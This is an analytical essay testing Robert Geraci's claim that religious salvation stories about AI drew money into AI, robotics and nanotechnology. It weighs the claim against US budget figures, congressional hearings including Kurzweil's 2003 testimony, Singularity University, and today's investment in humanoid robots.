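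In 2010 he also wrote that nobody knew how India's religions might affect robotics, and he later went there to find out. Writing for the International Society for Science and Religion, he recalled that dozens of Indian scientists and engineers began by telling him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other. But he told AI and Faith that some of their laboratories held Ayudha Puja, a Hindu festival at which people honour their tools. He conceded that a scholar of religion may find religion wherever they look.

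In *A tale of two futures*, Geraci contrasts Christian and Hindu views of time. In the Christian view, time runs in a line towards a final conflict and a new Jerusalem. In the Hindu view, the present age of misery, the kali yuga, gives way to a return of the first, glorious age. He argues that popular Indian ideas of science give technology a crucial role in that return. According to Blackwell's description of his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Indian scientists and futurists also took up American transhumanist beliefs but revised them in the light of Hindu values.

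So the Indian case shows only that technology's salvation story need not be Christian, not that technology can do without one. That makes Geraci's theory broader but also harder to test, since a scholar who counts both linear and cyclical stories as salvation will seldom fail to find one. Neither country's case includes a measure of support from budgets or opinion polls.

An older example fits the theory less well. Geraci describes how European clockmakers built extravagant mechanical figures because these brought them business, and how rulers displayed such figures as signs of wealth. The makers gained prestige and money from machines that people could see at work. Robots that walk or play football may bring a modern laboratory the same benefits.

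By 2026 Geraci had grown wary of contrasts between the West and everywhere else. He said on the Hunger for Wholeness podcast that good values exist in many cultures, including Western ones, but that too many people will abandon them for a technology job paying $400,000 a year. If he is right, salaries may shape AI more than beliefs about kami or the New Jerusalem do.

### A responsible myth

Geraci's latest book, *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026), challenges futurists who claim that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity from dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and AI itself. They also promise that success will bring immortality and travel to distant stars. These stories are closer to a request for funds than Moravec's prophecies were, because in them salvation depends on the spending.

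Geraci thinks people will need new technology to solve some problems, including climate change. He also wants to keep myth, and calls for a "responsible myth" that commits people to a shared civilisation. In Hunger for Wholeness' *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, he explained that the book grew out of a course on existential risk and that writing it made him a moral philosopher for the first time. His model for such a myth is the ancient Epic of Gilgamesh, which most readers remember for its hero's search for immortality but he values for its praise of civilisation. He admits that social media reward anger over agreement, so a myth about cooperation would start at a disadvantage.

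Geraci remains undecided about superintelligence but finds promises of shared abundance harder to believe. When he first read Moravec, uploading surprised him less than the prediction that everyone would own shares in the companies whose robots did all the work. He asked on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness why anyone who invented such a robot would hand over the shares. Musk has said that people don't need to save for retirement, and Geraci answers that if everyone is going to get a share, now would be a good time to start distributing them.

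He therefore favours political regulation. He cites Adam Smith, whom he reads as expecting markets to produce inequality and governments to redistribute wealth. He expects this to be very hard at present, because governments "are not necessarily working on behalf of the people".

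## Whether the stories moved money and policy

Geraci's evidence that salvation stories bring in money comes mostly from American science policy in the 2000s. He cites government conferences on human enhancement, a law on nanotechnology, a congressional report and a private school in California. These cases are a better test of his argument than magazine profiles, because Congress keeps transcripts and agencies publish their budgets.

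### The converging-technologies conferences

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds scientific research, and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on "converging technologies". This meant combining nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. According to the Foundation's *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), five people had begun planning the study that spring. Two of them, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, worked at the Foundation. Roco was its senior adviser for nanotechnology, and Bainbridge directed programmes there on information and intelligent systems.

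Geraci thinks belief in mind uploading and superintelligent cyborgs greatly influenced the conferences. Roco and Bainbridge wrote in the published proceedings that enhancing human performance should be a national priority at all levels of education. Bainbridge went further in a 2006 essay, implying that technology would eventually offer immortality and drive out religion by supplying real rewards in place of consolation. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible.

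So at least one believer had a job close to research funding, which is more than Geraci found at Carnegie Mellon. But he doesn't name a grant that Roco or Bainbridge approved, or a budget that either man enlarged, because of these beliefs. A month after the workshop's report was published, CNET said it was unclear whether anyone would act on it. CNET listed health, communication and national security among the main themes, and officials could support all three without any interest in immortality.

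The dates also fit Geraci's argument poorly. Federal spending on nanotechnology jumped from $270 million in fiscal year 2000 to $464 million in 2001, and the workshop took place after fiscal 2001 had ended. Some of the influence may have run the other way, with a well-funded nanotechnology programme giving the enthusiasts a platform.

### The nanotechnology act of 2003

Geraci's most specific claim is about the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). He writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others "led to Congress doubling its spending on nanotech research", but he gives no dates or amounts for the doubling.

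The nanotechnology bill already had support before Kurzweil commented on it. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican, and Mike Honda, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in February 2003. Mark (2003) reported in *Nanotechnology R&D Bill Introduced* that it would provide $2.1 billion over three years. The Bush administration had already made nanotechnology its top priority among civilian, non-medical research programmes that involved several agencies. At a first hearing, witnesses from IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cornell University and JP Morgan Partners endorsed the bill, according to SpaceNews. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech hearing gets Congress thinking on a grand small scale* described the bill as "not controversial" and reported that much of the testimony was about how fast foreign governments were investing.

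Kurzweil testified on 9 April at a second hearing, about nanotechnology's effects on society. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the House Committee on Science's transcript of the hearing, lists what concerns people had about the technology as the first question on the agenda. The background notes mention a magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that tiny self-replicating robots could help make humans "an endangered species", and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of them threaten humanity. The committee had asked Kurzweil to discuss such fears.

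Even so, he told the committee that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He said people would then be able to keep their bodies and brains healthy "more or less indefinitely" and overcome pollution, poverty, disease and ageing. He called the pursuit of such technology a moral imperative. His opening statement did not mention the more radical hope of leaving the body behind by uploading the mind.

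Later, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked the witnesses how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, hoped it would never happen and asked why public money should go towards "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil answered that the technology would enhance our species rather than replace it. In his best-known remark, he added that humans are the species that "inherently seeks to extend our own horizons". Geraci quotes this line as an example of Kurzweil speaking on behalf of the bill, though in context Kurzweil was trying to calm a worry that his own forecasts had helped to raise.

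That worry made its way into the act, which requires the nanotechnology programme to consider "societal concerns", including the enhancement of human intelligence and "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman introduced the idea into the House bill through an amendment. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that he also wanted to reserve five per cent of the research budget for studying social and ethical effects, because he thought nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". The committee voted that proposal down. In a later speech, *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), Sherman said he had urged the Pentagon's research agency to design useful computers that would lack self-awareness, or at least ambition.

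The wording therefore expresses concern, as Geraci himself says, but he still counts it as influence by Apocalyptic AI. He has a point, because Sherman cited Kurzweil's writings at the hearing and took his predicted dates seriously. But Apocalyptic AI is a hope of salvation, and some of Sherman's alarm came from people who expected disaster. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) traces his questions to warnings by scientists and by writers such as Crichton, so a thriller may have influenced the clause as much as Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* did.

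### Where the nanotechnology money went

Spending did double, but most of the increase came too early for Geraci's explanation to account for it. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding* lists a total of $464 million for fiscal year 2001 and $989 million for 2004. The amounts in the act start in 2005.

The act was also weaker than Geraci's sentence suggests. It authorised spending, setting out what Congress might provide later, but the actual money depended on separate yearly decisions. It covered only NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It did not cover the Defense Department or the National Institutes of Health, which both paid for a good deal of nanotechnology (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The figures for the five agencies in the act add up to the following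 totals, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Spent by all agencies | Spent by the five agencies in the act | Authorised for those five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | 298 | – |
| 2002 | 697 | 411 | – |
| 2003 | 760 | 460 | – |
| 2004 | 989 | 587 | – |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 674 | 810 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 724 | 890 |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 741 | 955 |
| 2008 | 1,554 | 769 | 1,024 |

The five agencies spent less than the authorised amount every year, and by 2008 they were a quarter below it. Their spending had nearly doubled in the three years before the act took effect, then rose by less than a third in the next four. About two-thirds of the growth between 2004 and 2008 came from agencies that the act did not cover. (The National Institutes of Health changed how it classified research in 2008, so its figure for that year isn't quite comparable with earlier ones.)

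Kurzweil's testimony doesn't seem to have raised the authorised sums much either. The House bill had grown to $2.36 billion by the time the committee approved it in May. The committee's press release, which SpaceNews published, mentions one increase, in the Energy Department's share, which Boehlert raised to match an energy bill the House had just passed.

A looser version of Geraci's claim could still be true despite these figures. "Kurzweil and others" might include people who had promoted nanotechnology long before 2003, such as Eric Drexler, and general excitement could have raised budgets in every agency, with or without an act. But the reasons members of Congress gave in public were mostly economic. They spoke of growth, foreign competitors, cancer treatments and sensors for detecting biological agents in the opening speeches of the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's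 *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). One member, Alcee Hastings, did say that nanotechnology held promise for "improving human performance", which echoes the title of the converging-technologies report.

The speakers on the House floor also relied on a forecast by the National Science Foundation, Roco's agency, that the nanotechnology market could reach $1 trillion by 2015. This was a grand promise, but it was about sales rather than machine salvation.

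The act gave robotics no budget of its own. Some nanotechnology research may have helped robot builders, for instance by improving sensors or chips, but Congress meant the money for something else. Geraci's claim is about funding for robotics and AI, so even a proven effect on nanotechnology budgets would support it only indirectly.

The people with the most ambitious plans for nanotechnology got rather little from Congress. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, told the hearing that building machines that could make products molecule by molecule would need substantial funding. She said disagreement over whether such machines were possible was blocking that funding, and asked for a review by unbiased physicists. Congress ordered a single study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to make materials and devices. Colvin, who worked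 on nanoparticles, pointed out that the government's list of technical goals included no self-replicating robots.

### The 2007 report and Singularity University

Kurzweil's ideas got a warmer reception in the Joint Economic Committee's study *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2007). Geraci reports that it cites Kurzweil, discusses the Singularity and concludes that, given that possibility, nanotechnology's effects on society are hard to overestimate. The study came out under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican, whose party was then in the minority. The Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* names a staff economist, Joseph Kennedy, as the apparent author. The study is good evidence that someone in Congress took the Singularity seriously, but a staff study doesn't commit Congress to anything.

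The study's effect on spending was probably small. It dismissed fears that runaway nanomachines would turn the world to "grey goo" and strongly endorsed the existing programme, according to Technology Law Source's *Congressional Paper Supports NNI* (2007). By then the programme had been growing for years. Spending rose by nine per cent in 2008, and the request for 2010 was slightly below the estimate for 2009.

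Geraci's European examples are even weaker. They include a paper for the British government that considered intelligent machines possible but unlikely, and a German exhibition train that displayed converging technologies. He doesn't connect either one to a change in any budget.

Singularity University supports his argument better, because Kurzweil's ideas clearly attracted money there. The school opened at NASA's Ames Research Park in California with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, which lasted nine weeks and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Geraci calls the school the "in many ways most dramatic" proof of how powerful Apocalyptic AI had become.

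But the money paid for a school, and robotics and AI made up one of its ten subjects, alongside others such as energy, law and finance. Peter Diamandis, the vice-chancellor, also offered executives something fairly worldly, a "forward looking radar" for technologies that might transform their companies in the next five to ten years. An executive could want that, and a student could want clever classmates and good connections, without expecting to live for ever. The case shows that Kurzweil's prestige could attract money for an institution that spread his ideas. It would support the claim about research funding only if some of the students or sponsors went on to pay for research because of what they learned there.

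### Why investors pay for AI and robots now

Private investment in AI and robots has since been much larger. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI has raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up. According to Deccan Herald, Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, has raised almost $2 billion since 2022. The US government spent a comparable amount on nanotechnology in 2008.

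The simplest explanation is that investors fund systems that work and sell, and it fits AI software well. Moravec and Kurzweil published their main books between 1988 and 2005, but the enormous investments came much later, when AI systems could do work that customers would pay for. The promises were already familiar by then, so they can't by themselves explain the timing of the investment. They might explain more about the early years, when somebody had to pay for research that did not yet work. A few rich believers could have mattered a great deal then, even if ordinary investors took over later.

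Humanoid robots are harder to explain this way, because investors are paying for machines that still can't do most of what their makers promise. Rodney Brooks has made this criticism most forcefully. He directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped create the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and built humanoid robots in the 1990s. In a September 2025 essay, he predicted that a lot of money would disappear over the next 15 years in attempts to get "any performance" out of today's humanoids.

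Brooks's main argument is that human dexterity depends on touch, and nobody has a good way to record and store what fingers feel. He therefore doubts that robots can learn to handle objects as people do from video of people at work. Companies hope to train them this way, much as they train other AI systems on text and images. He also thinks walking humanoids are dangerous, and says he wouldn't go within three feet of one, because the powerful machinery that makes them useful can hurt someone if the robot falls.

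Other roboticists disagree with Brooks. Some propose adding touch sensors, or collecting data from robots while people operate them remotely. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics argues that a general-purpose robot could be worth buying without matching human dexterity, which seems right, since a machine that only moved boxes would still have customers. Brooks has also been too pessimistic about AI in general. He doesn't expect people to create human-like intelligence for another 300 years, which recent progress makes very hard to believe. But his point about touch doesn't depend on that forecast.

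If Brooks is right about humanoids, investors have put in more money than the machines' abilities justify, and some kind of promise must be attracting it. Their makers' promises to investors are mostly about labour. Elon Musk has called building robots at scale "the infinite money glitch" and predicted that Tesla's Optimus could be five times as productive as a person, because it can work around the clock. 1X Technologies offers a household robot for $20,000, although its employees will have to control it remotely for some tasks.

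Moravec also expected robots to take over human work in the first stage of his future. An investor can fund that stage and ignore the later one in which minds leave their bodies. Venture capitalists find such bets attractive even when failure is likely because, as Belsunces Gonçalves explains, they accept high risk and no immediate profit for a chance of enormous growth. The market for everything a human worker can do is about as large as a market can be, so the prospect of a share in it can attract money as Geraci says the prospect of immortality does.

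Brooks's career also suggests that vision alone won't keep a robot company going. He co-founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 to make industrial robots that could work safely beside people. Researchers liked the robots, but industrial buyers didn't. The Roomba succeeded with a much more modest promise, then lost ground to Chinese models with better sensors. Brooks once told a student who wanted to start a company to think of a finished product as a sheet of graph paper on which a dissertation colours in one square. The other squares are manufacturing, reliability and deployment.

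Investors' public statements can't settle whether the stories influenced them, because investors may keep some of their reasons private. Private records written before the money moved would be better evidence. For the National Science Foundation, these would include reviewers' reports and programme officers' notes. If visions of human enhancement helped, proposals that contained them should have won funding more often than proposals without them that received the same technical ratings. For nanotechnology, the most useful records would be files from 1999 and 2000, just before spending jumped, that show what officials had read and whom they had listened to.

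For companies, the best documents would be the internal memos in which investors argued for a deal. A memo full of wage bills and sales forecasts would count against Geraci's argument, while one that treated superintelligence as humanity's destiny would support it. Investors' reactions would also be informative if humanoid robots disappoint. Those who wanted cheap labour should start to pull out. Those who stay may have had another reason for investing, or may just be patient about profits.
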